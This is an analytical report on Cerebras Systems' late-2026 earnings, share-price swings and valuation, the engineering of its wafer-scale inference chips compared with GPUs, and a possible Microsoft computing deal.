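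Cerebras was much less optimistic in August, when its forecasts implied an operating loss of about $70 million in the fourth quarter. It has since raised its revenue forecast for the quarter by about $50 million, but at a 39% margin this would improve the result by only about $20 million. The rest of the improvement has to come from better margins or lower spending. Lower spending could partly reflect data center delays, which would push some running costs into 2027 rather than eliminate them.

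### What tripling revenue would require

Cerebras plans to triple its revenue in 2027. Tripling the midpoint of its 2026 forecast would give $2.85 billion, slightly below the $2.92 billion analysts expected.

Cerebras's target in dollars may not have changed, though the new wording could look weaker than the "more than triple" it used in August. The 2026 forecast was lower then, and three times that figure was only about $2.66 billion. To reach $2.85 billion from the old base, Cerebras would have had to grow 3.2 times, which is also "more than triple".

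Cerebras would have to grow much faster than it has this year to reach $2.85 billion in revenue in 2027. Core revenue grew about 10% in each of the last two quarters. If fourth-quarter revenue is $320 million, it would then have to grow about 35% every quarter through 2027, passing $1 billion in the last quarter. The fourth-quarter forecast does imply 39% growth, but from a burst of hardware sales that Cerebras might not be able to repeat four times in a row.

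Cerebras can't easily rely on hardware sales to meet its 2027 plan. Even if it sold $175 million of hardware every quarter that year, twice its recent level, the total would be $700 million. Cloud services would have to bring in the other $2.15 billion, an average of nearly $540 million a quarter. They brought in $144.9 million in the third quarter of 2026.

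## Why did the shares jump, and did the gain last?

Cerebras shares closed at $97.75 on Thursday, November 12, shortly before the company published its results. The widely quoted gain of about 17% occurred in trading that evening and early the next morning. The gain over Friday's full session was probably about 11%. Two weeks later, the price was back below $97.75.

### From 17% to 11%

US stock exchanges hold their main session from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. New York time. Companies usually publish results after the session ends, and investors who want to react immediately trade on electronic markets. Fewer investors trade at those hours, so a modest order can move the price a lot.

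Cerebras was up 12% at 4:12 p.m., according to 每日经济新闻's *Cerebras Systems盘后上涨12%* (2026), a news flash from a Chinese business newspaper. Wheatley reported a gain of almost 18% by early evening. International Business Times gave a price of $115.06, up 17.7%, on Friday morning before the exchange opened. Reuters also published before the opening, so its report that the shares had surged "about 17% on Friday" does not give the result for the full day.

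The shares were up more than 18% four minutes into regular trading, according to 每日经济新闻's *AI芯片公司Cerebras大涨超18%* (2026). They then slipped. The best available figure for the end of the day is $108.72, from *Cerebras Systems Inc. (CBRS) Stock Analysis* on the stock-analysis site InTickers, dated Sunday, November 15. InTickers doesn't label the figure a closing price, but US exchanges are closed at weekends, so it should be Friday's last price or close to it.

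| New York time | Price | Change from November 12 close |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, November 12, close | $97.75 | |
| Thursday, 4:12 p.m. | about $109 | +12% |
| Thursday, early evening | about $115 | almost +18% |
| Friday, November 13, before the opening | $115.06 | +17.7% |
| Friday, 9:34 a.m. | above $115 | more than +18% |
| Friday, close (probable) | $108.72 | +11% |
| Friday, November 27, close | $94.24 | −4% |
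| Monday, November 30, close | $99.56 | +2% |
| Tuesday, December 1, 10:40 a.m. | $126.11 | +29% |
| Tuesday, December 1, close | about $116.77 | +19% |

Reuters estimated that the rally would add nearly $4 billion to Cerebras's market value if it held. By the end of Friday, the increase was about $2.7 billion, based on InTickers's count of 243 million shares.

### Which news moved the price?

Cerebras gave investors at least three pieces of good news: a higher revenue forecast, an adjusted profit when analysts expected a loss, and a new hyperscaler customer, Microsoft. News outlets ranked them differently. Reuters credited the profit and the forecast in its headline, International Business Times put Microsoft first, and Wheatley thought progress toward profitability may have impressed investors most. None of them could measure each item's effect on the share price, because all the news came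 out together.

The timing of the news helps a little to explain the jump, because Feldman named Microsoft only on the earnings call. The shares were up 12% at 4:12 p.m., almost certainly before the call, since June's call began an hour after the market closed. So about two thirds of the evening's rise came before most investors could have known the customer's name, though they already knew that Cerebras had signed a very large cloud company. The rest of the rise could reflect Microsoft's name, something else managers said, or investors who needed more than twelve minutes to read the accounts.

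Cerebras's new forecast could account for most of the 11% rise or none of it, depending on which year's revenue investors use to value the company. The middle of its 2026 revenue forecast, $950 million, is 7% above the $887 million analysts had expected. If investors value Cerebras at a fixed multiple of 2026 revenue, the forecast alone would lift the shares 7%. If they use 2027 revenue instead, it would add nothing, because Cerebras's plan to triple its revenue would still leave it slightly below what analysts expected for that year.

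Cerebras's adjusted profit beat analysts' forecasts by $68 million, about 0.3% of its market value, and most of the difference apparently came from outside its operations. The difference could have moved the shares much only if investors saw it as a sign that the business itself was close to making money.

The Microsoft deal has no published value. At Cerebras's long-run target margin of 60%, a contract would have to bring in about $4.5 billion of revenue to produce $2.7 billion of gross profit, before research and other overheads, and nothing disclosed so far suggests a contract of that size. Investors may instead have valued the deal as an endorsement that could help Cerebras win other customers, though no one can reliably estimate what that is worth. The forecast is the better-supported explanation for much of the gain, though the Microsoft deal plausibly contributed.

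### A bad autumn for AI shares

The report came as investors doubted that the enormous spending on AI would pay off. By November 11, Nvidia's shares were about 29% below their October peak, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Stock Adds 12.7% but Remains About 45% Below IPO Price* (2026). Cerebras's shares had recently hit their lowest price since listing, then rose 12.7% between November 6 and November 11, while Nvidia's fell 6.9%.

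That same week, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, and the chief financial officer took over temporarily. Nvidia's shares fell as much as 9% in late trading on Wednesday but closed 4.34% lower on Thursday, according to headlines in 每日经济新闻. This was another large late move that shrank during the regular session. Broadcom and AMD, which also sell AI chips, rose more than 5% on Thursday.

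Cerebras did not rise with Nvidia's other competitors. It closed about 45% below its $185 IPO price on Wednesday and 47.2% below it on Thursday, which implies a fall of roughly 4% in the session before its results. Some of Friday's gain may therefore have been Cerebras catching up with those companies. Reuters instead saw Huang's resignation as another worry for AI investors that Cerebras's results helped to calm.

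### Why did the shares fall after the June and August reports?

Cerebras had reported results twice before as a public company, and the shares fell both times. They had started very high, opening at $350 and closing at $311.07 on the first day of trading in May, according to *Shares of AI chipmaker Cerebras sink following first earnings report* (Wheatley, 2026).

The shares closed at $227.34 on June 23 and fell 11.4% to $201.44 that evening, according to MarketBeat's *Cerebras Systems Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Revenue had beaten forecasts, but Wheatley attributed the drop to the outlook for gross margin, which Cerebras expected to fall from 46.5% to between 36% and 38%. Managers called the pressure on cloud margins temporary but expected the hardware margin to return to the low 30s as favorable pricing in one contract ran out. Two days after the report, the shares were down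 nearly 8% in their second straight session of losses.

The August fall was larger, and the reasons given for it are weaker. The shares rose 11.6% on August 12 before the results came out, then fell 16% that evening (Rooprai and Cherney, 2026, *Cerebras shares plummet 16% after results fail to impress investors*, Reuters). By the next morning they were down more than 18%. Reuters pointed to revenue below analysts' estimates, a lower gross margin and falling hardware sales in *Cerebras slumps as mixed quarterly results test AI growth narrative* (2026).

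The revenue miss again appears to come from comparing GAAP revenue with a forecast for core revenue. Hardware sales had fallen only under GAAP. The core gross margin had fallen to 40.6%, but that was better than the 36% to 38% Cerebras had forecast. Morgan Stanley's analysts raised a more substantial worry, asking whether Cerebras could build capacity fast enough to meet its plans.

The fall may not have lasted long. The shares rose about 17% on August 17, to roughly $256, according to SentiSense's *Cerebras Shares Surge Up to 17% on OpenAI Partnership* (2026), a machine-written summary. If that price is right, the shares had nearly returned to their close of about $261 before the report. The summary's explanation, the OpenAI partnership, is doubtful because Cerebras had signed that agreement eight months earlier.

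In both August and November, Cerebras beat its own revenue forecast by a similar amount and raised its forecast for the year, yet the shares plunged after the August report and jumped after the November one. The November forecast was unusually strong, which explains some of the difference, but the starting price probably explains more. The August price of $261 made sense only if Cerebras grew rapidly for years, so any doubt could hurt the shares. By November they had fallen more than 60%, and the price already reflected many of the doubts.

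### What is Cerebras worth compared with its sales?

At $108.72 a share, Cerebras's 243 million shares gave it a market value of $26.4 billion, about 28 times the $950 million of core revenue it expects in 2026. If Cerebras triples its revenue to $2.85 billion in 2027, the same market value would be about 9 times revenue.

The share price depends heavily on next year's revenue, as the gap between 28 and 9 shows. If revenue only doubles, to $1.9 billion, and investors still pay about 9 times 2027 revenue, the shares would be worth roughly $72, a third less than on November 13.

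The number of shares could also grow. If OpenAI earned all 33.4 million shares under its warrant and the price stayed the same, Cerebras's market value would be about $30 billion, or 32 times 2026 revenue. Subtracting the $8.6 billion in cash that Cerebras held at the end of June from its current market value lowers the multiple from 28 to about 19, though the company needs much of that money for data centers.

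Cerebras's shares are also expensive relative to expected profits. At the end of November they cost about 53 times the earnings analysts forecast for the next 12 months, according to Reuters' *Cerebras shares surge 26% on Nvidia partnership* (2026). The ratio was 34 for Intel, 25 for AMD and just under 10 for Nvidia. At a price of $99.56, a ratio of 53 implies earnings of about $1.86 a share over the year, nearly four times what Cerebras would earn in a year at the third quarter's rate of 12 cents a share.

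The 13 analysts who cover the stock still rated it "buy" on average, and their median price target was $207, more than double the price at the time. InTickers rated it "sell". Price targets tend to follow the market. In August the median was about $300, 15% above the previous close, and analysts had since cut it by nearly a third while the shares fell more than 60%.

### From the November report to the Nvidia partnership

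Cerebras shares had lost their gain from the November report by the end of the month. They closed at $94.24 on Friday, November 27, and at $99.56 the following Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Systems Rises 5.65% Yet Closes Below Daily EMAs* (2026).

A stock this volatile can lose an 11% gain without any bad news. EconoTimes gives its average true range over 14 sessions as $11.04. This measures the typical gap between a day's high and low, including any jump from the previous close. The shares gained $10.97 on November 13. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a stock can move $11 during a day and finish where it started, but a move of that size was ordinary for Cerebras.

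The shares jumped again on December 1, after Cerebras and Nvidia announced a "multiyear strategic collaboration" (NVIDIA, 2026) to split inference between their systems, with Nvidia's GPUs processing the prompts and Cerebras's machines generating the answers. Inquisitr's *Cerebras shares jump more than 19% on multiyear AI inference deal* (2026) cited gains of 19% to nearly 27% from other outlets, depending on when each checked the price. The shares closed up 17.29%, according to 第一财经's *Cerebras与英伟达达成AI推理合作，股价大涨17.29%* (2026), which put them at about $116.77. As on November 13, they had lost about a third of the early gain by the close.

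The December jump is easier to interpret than November's because it didn't coincide with an earnings report. Investors added about $4 billion to Cerebras's value for a partnership with no published price. That makes it more believable that the Microsoft deal, which also had no published price, contributed to the November gain. But the December partnership may have impressed investors more because it was with Cerebras's main competitor.

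The shares closed on December 1 still 37% below the IPO price. An investor who bought in the first minutes of trading on November 13, at a little over $115, was up about a dollar a share by that close.

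## How does a wafer-sized chip generate text faster than GPUs, and what does the speed cost?

Cerebras's chip is fast because it holds the model in memory on the same silicon as its processor cores, which can read that memory thousands of times faster than a GPU reads its own. But each wafer's memory is small, so storing a large model can take dozens of wafers. Partly for this reason, Cerebras has begun to share the work with chips from AMD, Amazon and Nvidia.

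### Why a GPU writes slowly for one user

In prefill, the model has the whole prompt, so the chip can work on thousands of tokens at once. It fetches a block of the model's weights (the billions of numbers adjusted during training) and applies it to every token in the prompt before fetching the next block. Prefill speed therefore depends mostly on how fast the chip can multiply.

In decode, the model writes one token at a time. For each token, a chip serving a single user fetches all the weights it needs from memory and does one multiplication and one addition with each. The fetching takes far longer than the arithmetic. A GPU's arithmetic units often sit idle during long answers while still drawing power, according to *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026).

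A simple division gives the highest speed one user can get:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the chip can read from memory each second. For each token, the chip mainly reads the model's weights. It also reads the key-value (KV) cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the chip doesn't have to process those tokens again. The cache is small in a short conversation, so the example below ignores it.

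### An example with 70 billion parameters

A model with 70 billion weights, also called parameters, takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Each GPU in Nvidia's GB300 systems has 288 gigabytes of memory, enough for the whole model, and reads about 8,000 gigabytes a second. If the model uses every weight for each token, the limit is about 57 tokens per second (8,000 divided by 140). Nvidia's newer Rubin GPU reads about 22,000 gigabytes a second, which raises the limit to about 157. The limit is also higher for the many newer models that use only a fraction of their weights for each token.

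Operators can partly get around this limit. Splitting every layer of the model among eight GB300 GPUs raises the limit to about 457, because the GPUs read their shares at the same time. But the GPUs then have to exchange results at every layer, and this communication is hard to speed up in a large cluster, according to *WaferLLM* (2025). Operators can also have a small model predict several tokens ahead and the large model check them in one pass, so that each reading of the weights can yield more than one token.

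A Cerebras wafer reads 21.6 million gigabytes a second but holds only 44 gigabytes. The model's weights would fill 3.2 wafers, so it needs four, each holding about a quarter of the layers. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026), an analysis for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Cerebras ran a Llama model of this size on four wafers.

Each token passes through the four wafers in order, so for a single user only one wafer is working at any moment. The total reading time is therefore the same as if one wafer read all 140 gigabytes. This limits the speed to about 154,000 tokens per second, 2,700 times the limit for one GB300 GPU.

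Real speeds are far below that limit. In October 2024 Cerebras published a measurement by Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company, of 2,100 tokens per second on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which is 1.4% of the limit. This was still 16 times as fast as the fastest known GPU service, which therefore ran at about 130 tokens per second.

At 2,100 tokens per second, each token takes 476 microseconds (millionths of a second). A rough breakdown shows how little of that time goes on reading memory:

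| Step | Microseconds per token |
|---|---|
| Reading 140 gigabytes of weights | 6.5 |
| Multiplying and adding, at the wafer's estimated peak speed | 9 |
| Passing data between wafers, four times at 5 microseconds | 20 |
| Everything else | about 440 |

Most of the remaining time is probably spent on coordination inside each wafer. This Llama model has 80 layers, and each has to wait for the one before it. Within a layer, thousands of cores each compute a small piece and then combine their results. The 440 microseconds average only 5.5 per layer, but in total they far exceed the time spent reading from memory. Faster memory would therefore have helped very little, but Cerebras said a single software release had just tripled its speed.

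GPUs also fall short of their limits, though by less. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports that Nvidia's older H100 used 27% of its peak bandwidth when it ran models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for one user. The paper attributes this to delays in launching each small step of the computation. Cerebras's 2024 announcement claimed 7,000 times the H100's bandwidth but a 16-fold advantage in speed, so bandwidth ratios are a poor guide to the speed users get.

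### How the wafer works

The wafer's memory is SRAM, made of transistors on the same silicon as the cores. A GPU has some SRAM too, around 100 megabytes, but it keeps the model in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. HBM is slower but much denser. One stack holds 36 gigabytes, nearly as much as a whole Cerebras wafer, and a GB300 GPU has eight stacks.

Cerebras devotes about half of the wafer's area to SRAM, which it spreads among the cores. Chipmaking machines can print a pattern of at most 858 square millimeters at a time, so the factory prints the same smaller pattern 84 times across the wafer. The factory would normally saw along the gaps between the patterns, but for Cerebras it runs wires across them, so data can cross the wafer without passing through a circuit board or cable. According to *WaferLLM*, moving a bit this way takes roughly a hundredth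 of the energy needed to move it between separate chips.

Every wafer has defects. A normal chipmaker cuts the wafer up and throws away the bad chips, but Cerebras keeps the wafer whole, so it has to tolerate the defects. Its cores are very small, so a defect disables only a little of the wafer, and Cerebras uses 900,000 of the 970,000 cores, leaving the rest as spares. The factory also customizes the upper layers of wiring for each batch to route around the bad cores. Nearly every wafer ends up usable, according to Xie and colleagues.

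Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* argues that the difficulty of getting usable wafers greatly raises the cost. This can be true even if most wafers end up usable, because the custom wiring is expensive.

Power and heat are harder to manage than on a normal chip. The wafer in a CS-3 draws about 25 kilowatts at roughly 1 volt, so the system has to deliver around 25,000 amperes to a piece of silicon 21.5 centimeters across. The silicon and the circuit board beneath it also expand by different amounts as they warm up, enough to crack a conventional package. Cerebras therefore designed its own connector and a polished copper cooling plate that can slide against the wafer.

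The CS-3 needs nearly three times as much cooling water per kilowatt as Nvidia's reference design, and the water must be colder. Cerebras supplies water at about 21°C at its Oklahoma data center, while Nvidia's GB200 racks can take water as warm as 45°C. Outside air can often cool the water for Nvidia's racks, but Cerebras needs large chillers.

Xie and colleagues estimate that the wafer costs about $20,000 from the manufacturer, TSMC, while the parts for a complete CS-3 and its memory server cost about $450,000. The custom wiring, power modules and cooling account for much of the difference.

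### The CS-3, CS-4 and CS-5

Cerebras (2026) introduced the CS-4 in August and planned to ship the first units by the end of September. The system has three wafers instead of one.

| | CS-3 | CS-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 1 | 3 |
| On-chip memory | 44 GB | 132 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 21.6 PB/s | 129.6 PB/s |
| Advertised computing speed | 125 petaflops | 750 petaflops |
| Connection to other machines | 1.2 terabits/s | 7.2 terabits/s |
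| Delay between wafers | 5 microseconds | as low as 2 microseconds |
| Power (SemiAnalysis estimates) | 23–25 kW | 125–135 kW |

Cerebras's advertised speeds include multiplications by zero that the chip can skip, and the company has disclosed no figure that excludes them, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Xie and colleagues estimate that without them the CS-3 runs at 15.6 petaflops (quadrillion arithmetic operations per second), one eighth of its advertised speed.

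The CS-4 uses the same basic chip as the CS-3 but runs it at twice the clock speed, according to *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026). Cerebras achieved this by nearly doubling the power to each wafer and improving the cooling. Bandwidth per wafer doubled, but memory stayed at 44 gigabytes.

Cerebras says the CS-4 delivers up to 10 times as much throughput per watt as the CS-3. Xie and colleagues expect a slight improvement at best, since power rises almost as much as speed. The wafer alone can't explain a tenfold gain, so most of it would have to come from how customers use the system, such as having other chips process the prompts.

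The CS-5, planned for 2027, will have a new wafer. Cerebras' *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026) gives targets for the CS-5 of up to 10,000 tokens per second per user on medium-sized open models and up to 5,000 on the largest models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For the largest models, Cerebras also aims for 3 million tokens per second per megawatt. If the CS-5 reached both targets at once, a megawatt would serve 600 users at 5,000 tokens per second each.

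Adding more memory to the wafer will be harder because SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking with newer manufacturing methods. The first wafer had 18 gigabytes, the second 40 and the third 44. Giving more of the wafer to memory would take area from the cores. For the CS-6, Cerebras plans to stack a different, denser kind of memory on top of the wafer. Xie and colleagues doubt that this will be quick or easy, because the layers have to stay bonded across a whole wafer that runs hot.

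### Why GPUs can serve more users

A GPU generates text more efficiently when it serves many users at once, because it can read each weight once and apply it to all their requests, a technique called batching. With 32 users, the GPU in the 70-billion-parameter example could produce up to about 1,800 tokens per second in total, while each user still got up to 57. The real total would be lower because the GPU also has to read every user's KV cache.

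The caches have to fit in memory, and the wafer has much less room for them. Once the weights are loaded, four wafers have 36 gigabytes left, while a single GB300 GPU has 148. Xie and colleagues estimate that 24 CS-3 systems cost as much as five GB300 racks, or about 15 GPUs for each CS-3. The price of four CS-3s would therefore buy about 60 GPUs. If each GPU held its own copy of the model, together they would have nearly 250 times as much room for caches as the four wafers.

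The Llama model's cache uses about a third of a megabyte per token, so 36 gigabytes holds roughly 110,000 tokens, shared among all users. Xie and colleagues collected about 432,000 requests from AI coding tools and found that a typical one contained 96,300 tokens. Four wafers could hold only one such request at a time. Newer models compress their caches much more, which helps Cerebras, but people are also sending longer prompts.

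Cerebras can't easily solve the problem by keeping the weights elsewhere and sending them to the wafer as needed. *MLSYSIM* (2026) estimates that streaming a 180-billion-parameter model to a wafer would take 300 milliseconds per token for one user, 14 times as long as on five H100 GPUs. That estimate looks optimistic because it is based on a connection of 1.2 terabytes a second, eight times the 1.2 terabits a second that Cerebras publishes for the CS-3. At the published speed, each token would take 2.4 seconds.

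The connection is slow because of how the factory makes the wafer. All 84 patterns have to be identical, so Cerebras can't add ports only at the edge. It would have to put them in every pattern, and those in the middle would take up space without connecting to anything.

A large model therefore needs a lot of wafers. Xie and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, needs at least 20 Cerebras systems to handle its longest prompts and about 40 to serve 256 requests at once. Forty systems would cost more than $20 million and draw about a megawatt.

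Large models can run across many wafers, as OpenAI showed in August when it began offering GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model at the time, on Cerebras machines. Stratechery argued in May that Cerebras makes little sense once a model or its cache outgrows the wafer's memory, and that may still be true because of the cost. Xie and colleagues think OpenAI will probably limit Sol's prompts on Cerebras to about 256,000 tokens to save memory, although the model can handle about a million.

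### Sharing the work with other chips

Disaggregated inference reduces the number of wafers a service needs by moving prefill to other hardware. Prefill depends on arithmetic throughput, and a wafer has little for its price. Xie and colleagues estimate that a wafer delivers 15.6 petaflops, about the same as the 15 petaflops of one GB300 GPU, although the GPU figure is for less precise arithmetic.

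In the version that AMD and Cerebras announced in July 2026, AMD's GPUs process the prompt and build the KV cache. The cache then travels over a network to the Cerebras machines, which generate the answer. Xie and colleagues say the CS-4's new networking module seems designed especially to connect with Amazon's Trainium servers.

GeekRadar's *NVIDIA and Cerebras split an AI answer between two machines* (2026) points out that the user now has to wait for the network as well as the chips. The delay should be short. With the Llama model, a 10,000-token prompt produces a cache of about 3.3 gigabytes. Each of the four wafers needs only the part for its own layers, which would take about 5.5 milliseconds to arrive over a CS-3's connection. Cerebras could generate about 11 tokens in that time. For a prompt ten times as long, the transfer would take about 55 milliseconds.

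Cerebras's claim that this raises throughput by up to five times has two sources:

- In July, AMD (2026) based its figure on modeling that it did with Cerebras, using Kimi 2.6, a model with a trillion parameters. They compared AMD's Helios racks and Cerebras wafers working together with Cerebras wafers alone, in tokens per second per kilowatt.
- In November, Talpade (2026), in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference*, reported a fivefold gain per megawatt in actual use. Cerebras measured it on November 14 on its own cloud service, with AMD GPUs, CS-3 systems and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B. The published chart covers about four hours.

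The November result is better evidence because it came from a working service, but Cerebras took the measurement itself, on a model with about an eighth of Kimi's parameters. Cerebras expects the same gain with Amazon's Trainium, but neither published result used that chip.

Both results also compare the combined system with Cerebras machines alone, so they don't show that the combined system produces five times as many tokens as a GPU system using the same amount of power. A GPU system might well produce more in total if its users accept slower answers. Neither result measures cost, and an operator has to buy the extra GPUs.

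The gain from moving prompts to GPUs should vary a lot with the kind of work. If wafers spend 80% of their time on prompts, moving all the prompts to GPUs lets the wafers generate five times as many answers. If they spend half their time on prompts, they can generate at most twice as many. Counting the GPUs' power lowers both figures. Coding tools often send long prompts, so they should benefit more than a chatbot that gives long answers to short questions.

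The split also commits the buyer to a particular ratio of the two kinds of chip. If users' prompts become shorter or answers longer, some of the GPUs will have too little to do. Nvidia says operators can switch its GPUs to other work, which partly solves the problem in its version of the split. But Cerebras machines are a poor substitute for GPUs when prefill capacity is short.

### Measured speeds and prices

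Most of the speeds published since the 2024 Llama test come from companies with a stake in the result. OpenAI, which holds a warrant for Cerebras shares, reports in *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol generates up to 750 tokens per second on Cerebras. It says this is up to 14 times as fast as its standard service, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second. OpenAI's paying customers can time the answers themselves, though at first only a selected group had access, according to Cerebras's *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026).

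The software developer Simon Willison reported in August 2025 that Cerebras was also claiming 2,000 tokens per second for Qwen3-Coder, an open coding model with 480 billion parameters.

| Date | Model | Tokens per second per user | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Llama, 70 billion parameters | 2,100 | Artificial Analysis (independent) |
| August 2025 | Qwen3-Coder, 480 billion | 2,000 | Cerebras |
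| August 2025 | gpt-oss-120B | 3,000 | Cerebras |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | more than 1,000 | Cerebras and OpenAI |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | up to 750 | OpenAI and Cerebras |
| August 2026 | gpt-oss-120B on the CS-4 | more than 4,400 | Cerebras |

On gpt-oss-120B, the CS-4's speed is about 1.5 times the figure from a year earlier, although Cerebras says the new system is up to twice as fast as the CS-3. The smaller gain would make sense if coordination between cores, rather than memory, takes up much of the time.

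Sol generates 750 tokens per second, much slower than the smaller models, so each token takes 1,333 microseconds. OpenAI hasn't published Sol's size, but if it needed 40 CS-3 wafers, passing data between them would take about 200 of those microseconds. Sol's extra layers could account for more of the time, and OpenAI may also accept a lower speed to serve more users on each wafer. Xie and colleagues put the CS-3's speed on the most advanced models at 2,000 tokens per second, well above Sol's 750.

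Cerebras claims the CS-4 is up to 30 times as fast as GPU systems, but it based the claim on one model, gpt-oss-120B, and didn't name the GPU systems, according to The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system*. The claim implies that those systems generate about 147 tokens per second. Xie and colleagues at SemiAnalysis consider it fair, since they expect GPUs of Nvidia's current Blackwell generation to generate about 100 in realistic use and 200 at most. However, SemiAnalysis isn't entirely detached, because its founder, Dylan Patel, praised the CS-4 in Cerebras's press release. Cerebras's comparison also leaves out Nvidia's fast-inference products.

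Cerebras hasn't announced a price for the CS-4, according to Techzine's *Cerebras launches CS-4 for faster AI inference*. Xie and colleagues think the parts may cost about as much per wafer as the CS-3's. If so, customers would get nearly twice the speed for similar money. In August 2025, Cerebras's coding service cost programmers $50 a month for up to 1,000 messages a day, or $200 a month for up to 5,000 a day.

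OpenAI charges $20 per million output tokens for Sol at standard speed, according to its *GPT-5.6 Sol*. A program generating 750 tokens per second nonstop would produce 2.7 million in an hour, which would cost $54 at that price. A fast service may cost considerably more. Xie and colleagues report that Anthropic charged six times its normal price for a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that was at first about 2.5 times as fast.

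## Why would Microsoft buy computing from Cerebras?

Microsoft had not published its reasons when Cerebras disclosed the deal on November 12, so they have to be inferred. The most plausible reason is speed, because coding assistants and other AI agents could finish their work much sooner on Cerebras machines. Microsoft is also short of computing capacity, but Cerebras is too small to relieve much of the shortage. Microsoft's plans for its own chips suggest that the purchase is modest, perhaps a trial.

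### Microsoft's shortage of computing capacity

Microsoft has acknowledged the shortage. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," chief financial officer Amy Hood told analysts on October 28, 2026, according to *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026). Hood had admitted a year earlier that Microsoft was behind, and the company planned at the time to raise its AI capacity by 80% within the fiscal year (Directions on Microsoft, 2025).

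Microsoft has been spending heavily to catch up. Its capital spending was $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $34.9 billion a year earlier, and Hood expected about $170 billion for the calendar year. On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) said it had added another gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of capacity in three months.

Microsoft also rents capacity from other companies, and some of it is arriving late. Microsoft had forecast capital spending of more than $50 billion for the third quarter, according to *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026). Actual spending was lower, and Hood said this was partly because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. Microsoft counts some long data center leases as capital spending, so a late building lowers the total. If late deliveries explained the whole gap, the missing capacity would be worth roughly $5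 billion.

Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 48% despite the delays. Its revenue of $33.17 billion beat the $32.32 billion analysts had expected, according to *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026). But Microsoft has also promised a lot of computing to others. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing between November 2026 and May 2033, or about $6.8 billion a year.

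Buying computing from Cerebras could free some of Microsoft's GPUs to sell to cloud customers, if Microsoft moved some of its own products' work to Cerebras machines. Microsoft said in July that customers quickly bought any capacity it added. There is no direct evidence that it signed for this reason, and the capacity freed would be small compared with Microsoft's own expansion. At a gigawatt every three months, Microsoft adds about 11 megawatts a day, so a 50-megawatt contract with Cerebras would equal less than five days of expansion. Even the 750 megawatts that OpenAI has ordered from Cerebras is less than Microsoft added in a single quarter.

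Whether Cerebras can help also depends on what Microsoft is short of. If Microsoft has buildings and power but is waiting for GPUs, it could install Cerebras machines instead, which is the opportunity Feldman described in November. If it lacks buildings or power, buying more machines won't help. It could rent machines in Cerebras's data centers, but Cerebras doesn't have enough data center space either.

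### Which products would gain from faster answers?

Microsoft cares about speed, and it is reasonable to infer that this led it to Cerebras. Chief executive Satya Nadella said in July that customers choose models partly by latency, the time a user has to wait. He also said Microsoft had cut the latency of Copilot, its AI assistant for office work, by 25% in one quarter.

The product with the most to gain is probably GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant with 50 million users. It belongs to GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing code. Programmers increasingly give such assistants whole tasks, and the software then works as an agent, calling a language model repeatedly to plan, write, test and correct the code. Each call has to wait for the previous one, so delays add up. General Compute, a small cloud company with a commercial interest because it is installing Cerebras systems, made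 this argument in September when it announced its own agreement.

The table compares writing speeds of 75 and 750 tokens per second. OpenAI advertises up to 750 for GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras, and 75 is a little above Sol's standard speed. The tasks are invented, and the times don't include reading the prompts.

| Task | Tokens written | Wait at 75 tokens/s | Wait at 750 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|
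| Chat answer | 300 | 4 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Bug fix: 20 calls of 600 tokens | 12,000 | 2 minutes 40 seconds | 16 seconds |
| The same fix, plus 1 minute of running tests | 12,000 | 3 minutes 40 seconds | 1 minute 16 seconds |
| New feature: 100 calls of 1,000 tokens, plus 5 minutes of running tests | 100,000 | about 27 minutes | about 7 minutes |

Someone reading a chat answer would barely benefit from the extra speed, because the text already appears faster than most people read. The bug fix takes a tenth of the time if the model does all the work, but about a third of the time if tests are included, because Cerebras machines don't speed up the tests.

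Whether the time saved is worth paying for depends on what the programmer does while waiting. At OpenAI's standard price for Sol, $20 per million output tokens, the 12,000 tokens in the bug fix cost 24 cents. If a fast version cost six times as much, as Anthropic's fast version of Claude Opus once did, the same tokens would cost $1.44. The extra $1.20 saves 2 minutes and 24 seconds, which is worth about $4 if a programmer who costs $100 an hour sits waiting. If the programmer has moved on to something else, or left the agent running overnight, the saving is worth very little.

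Microsoft can now charge for speed because GitHub Copilot introduced usage-based billing in June, after heavier use had cut into Microsoft's profit margins. Under a flat monthly fee, Microsoft would have had to absorb the cost of a fast mode or raise everyone's price, but now it can charge only the people who want the speed. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that agents' consumption of GitHub credits more than doubled in the third quarter.

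Microsoft could use Cerebras in Copilot without offering customers a separate fast mode. Millward reports that 90% of Copilot queries went through an "auto mode", which picks a model for each task by quality, speed and cost. Microsoft could send the most urgent or longest-running tasks to Cerebras and everything else to cheaper hardware.

### Which models could Microsoft run on Cerebras?

Microsoft sells OpenAI's latest models through Foundry, its service for businesses that build on AI models. Much of the engineering needed to adapt a leading model to the wafer is done, because OpenAI already runs Sol on Cerebras machines. Microsoft could in principle offer a fast version of Sol to Foundry's 100,000 customers without repeating that work.

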